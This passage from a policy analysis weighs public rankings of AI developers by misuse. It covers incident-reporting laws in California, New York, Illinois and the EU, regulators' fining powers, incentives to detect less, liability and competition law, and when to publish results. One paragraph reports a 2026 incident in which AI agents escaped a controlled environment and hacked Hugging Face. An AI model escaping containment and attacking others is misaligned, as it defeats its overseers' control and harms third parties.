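All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. California and New York exempt the incident reports from their public-records laws, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms for New York, so a journalist can't request the reports and build a ranking from them. The yearly totals go to the governor and legislature without company names, somewhat like the coded results in the Dutch ISP study.

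Large developers in all three states must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments under their own names, though they may redact trade secrets and security details. Illinois will also require an independent audit every year. These documents would help people who grade policies, but they contain no misuse rate. Audits of how well companies follow their own frameworks are also hard to compare, because a vague framework is easier to follow.

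Under the EU code, developers report in more detail, covering what happened, who was harmed, what part the model played and what they did about it. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). An official could use this material to compare companies privately, though it concerns serious incidents and not everyday misuse.

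A 2026 incident showed how high California's reporting threshold is. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, SB 53 did not require the incident to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable in the EU, but that future incidents may not be. No person was misusing the model in this case, but if a hack of another company falls below California's threshold, most human misuse will too.

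### How much regulators can do about it

Regulators have more power over AI developers than the Dutch authorities had over ISPs. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3 percent would be $600 million. The highest fine in the New York and Illinois laws is $3 million, which would have little effect on a company that size.

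The Commission has begun to use these powers. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had also filed a serious-incident report that the law may not have required (Hennis 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Developers may prefer to report too much when the regulator is already questioning them.

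The threat of regulation is less certain in the United States. In November 2026 a state report recommended that California set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting, require independent testing and give itself the power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the federal government has told its agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. WSGR Data Advisor reports that it had not challenged the California or New York laws as of July. In the publication's view, Illinois is more exposed to a challenge because of its audits.

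A comparison with Finland suggests that legal duties can lower infection rates where a ranking alone may not. Finland was the only country van Eeten studied where the regulator could legally compel ISPs to clean up, and Finnish ISPs were the only ones with consistently lower infection rates than the Dutch. But Finland is one small country and may differ in many other ways.

The other comparison comes from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. Since April 2024, its contracts have required companies that sell domain names to act on well-supported reports of phishing, botnets and similar abuse. SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rose from 84 to 94 percent by the end of that year. ICANN calculated these figures itself and had no comparison group, so they are encouraging but not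 conclusive.

### The incentive to detect less

A developer can lower its number of recorded misusers by having fewer misusers or by finding fewer of them. Finding fewer is cheaper and avoids arguments with customers. For example, a developer could stop keeping old conversations, which would please people who value their privacy and give investigators fewer conversations to review.

Some reporting rules add to this incentive. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report. EU hosting law similarly protects a company from liability for customers' illegal material as long as the company doesn't actually know about it. The EU code partly counters this incentive by having developers check news reports, research and incident databases, and by giving users and outsiders a way to report incidents.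 California also accepts reports from the public through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The choice of score matters even more. If planted test accounts show that a developer catches a share *d* of misusers, and it banned *B* of them, the estimated number it missed is

missed misusers = B × (1 − d) ÷ d

The table applies this to the earlier invented developer with 100 million users and 10,000 misusers, before and after it cuts back on detection.

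| Per million users | Finds 80% of misusers | Finds 40% of misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 80 | 40 |
| Estimated misusers in total | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated misusers missed | 20 | 60 |

In a ranking by bans, the developer looks twice as good after the cut. In a ranking by the estimated total of misusers, its score doesn't change, so it gets no reward for catching them. The developer looks worse only in a ranking by missed misusers, because their number triples. That number falls if the developer deters misusers from signing up.

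Developers are unlikely to stop looking for misuse altogether. They want to catch customers who copy their models or pay with stolen cards, and an attack that makes the news can embarrass them regardless of their rank. The greater danger is that they would look less for the types of misuse that harm only third parties, which are the ones a ranking is supposed to address.

### Liability and competition law

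Lawyers may advise a developer against sharing misuse figures because a victim's lawyer could use them in court. A developer that knows it misses 60 misusers per million users may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle is untested. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois and New York laws, but that alone would not stop a victim from using a published figure in an ordinary negligence case.

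The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would make developers less nervous about disclosure. But it would reward them for publishing documents even if the documents did not reduce harm, and it would remove one of the stronger reasons to prevent misuse.

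Van Eeten gives an example of how strong that reason can be. Samsung was slow to pass on security updates for its phones, although Google had already written them and passing them on would have cost little. But when batteries in one model began catching fire, product-liability law applied, and Samsung recalled the phone. It then sent owners who had kept theirs an update that stopped it from charging. A misuse ranking would put more pressure on developers if a bad score also made a lawsuit more likely, although they would then dispute its method more strongly.

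Competition law is a small obstacle to publishing abuse rates, as long as an independent body handles the figures. It is a bigger obstacle to joint action on safeguards. Dutch ISPs could jointly promise to quarantine infected customers partly because the telecoms regulator had started the project. If AI developers agreed to refuse certain customers or withhold certain features, they would be limiting what people can buy, so they would be wise to have a regulator propose the agreement.

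### A small market in a race

So few companies sell the most capable models that a ranking could cover nearly all of the market. New York's regulator will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. These companies each have over $500 million in yearly revenue, so they can afford substantial safeguards. Some also advertise themselves as unusually responsible, which gives them more to lose from ranking last.

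Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wants SB 53 "amended to expand safeguards". The company may want to look responsible, or to shape rules that it expects anyway. It may also want to bind its competitors to the same rules, which was part of the appeal of the Dutch agreement in 2009.

Unlike ISPs, however, AI developers are racing each other to release a new product every few months. Cleaning up infections cost ISPs money but rarely delayed anything important. A safeguard that delays a new AI model, or makes it less useful to programmers, could cost a developer far more than an abuse desk cost an ISP.

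Some rivals would also stay outside any arrangement. SB 53 doesn't cover models trained with computing power below its threshold, though the law says such models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Chinese developers report misuse to their own authorities. Test accounts could still be used to rank many of these companies without their consent, but a company with few customers in Europe or America may not care where it ranks.

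Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because developers cannot ban someone who runs a model at home, whatever pressure a ranking puts on them. If developers caught 6,000 more misusers and 4,000 of them switched to a downloaded model, the gain would be much smaller than the ranking suggested. There would still be some gain, because the other 2,000 would have stopped and some who switched would have a less capable tool. ISPs hardly faced this problem, because an infected computer does not switch providers by itself.

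A ranking seems most likely to influence a developer that is near the bottom, sells to the public and can fix the problem without losing many customers. If the fix would make a developer fall behind its competitors, the ranking would probably need a regulator's backing.

### Publishing at once or after a private round

Researchers could publish the first results immediately or show them privately to the developers before publishing. Immediate publication puts pressure on companies from the start and leaves less time for lobbying. Private emails had no detectable effect in the American experiment, which also counts against showing developers the results first.

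But an email that nobody else will see is a weak form of private comparison. A private round for AI developers should copy the Dutch meeting instead. Developers would comment on the method beforehand, all of them would see one another's scores, and a regulator would receive the full table.

A private round would also catch mistakes before publication. The errors in the Dutch CSAM monitor and in Amazon's reports to NCMEC came to light only after the figures were public. A similar error in the first public ranking of AI developers could discredit the whole project.

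Another reason to delay publication, which hardly arose with ISPs, is that criminals could use a table of the developers that miss the most misusers to choose where to go. Security researchers usually give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, and a developer with poor detection would benefit from the same opportunity. Six months might be enough, since the worst Dutch ISPs improved within months of their meeting.

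The main risk is that the public round never happens. Companies that dislike their scores will ask for better data, another consultation or a different denominator, and some of those requests will be reasonable. Dutch ISPs still had no public ranking in 2016, years after they were ranked privately. The organisers should therefore set the publication date before anyone sees a score, and say in advance that they will list any developer that withholds its data.

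The organisers could also use the delay to test whether publishing results reduces misuse more than keeping them private. There are too few developers to divide into a public and a private group, but the organisers could randomly choose which types of misuse to publish first. For example, they might publish fraud results in the first year and keep malicious-software results private until the second. If fraud then fell faster than malicious software at most developers, publicity would be a likely reason. The test would be rough, because the two types of misuse may follow different trends and a developer may improve its detection of both at once.
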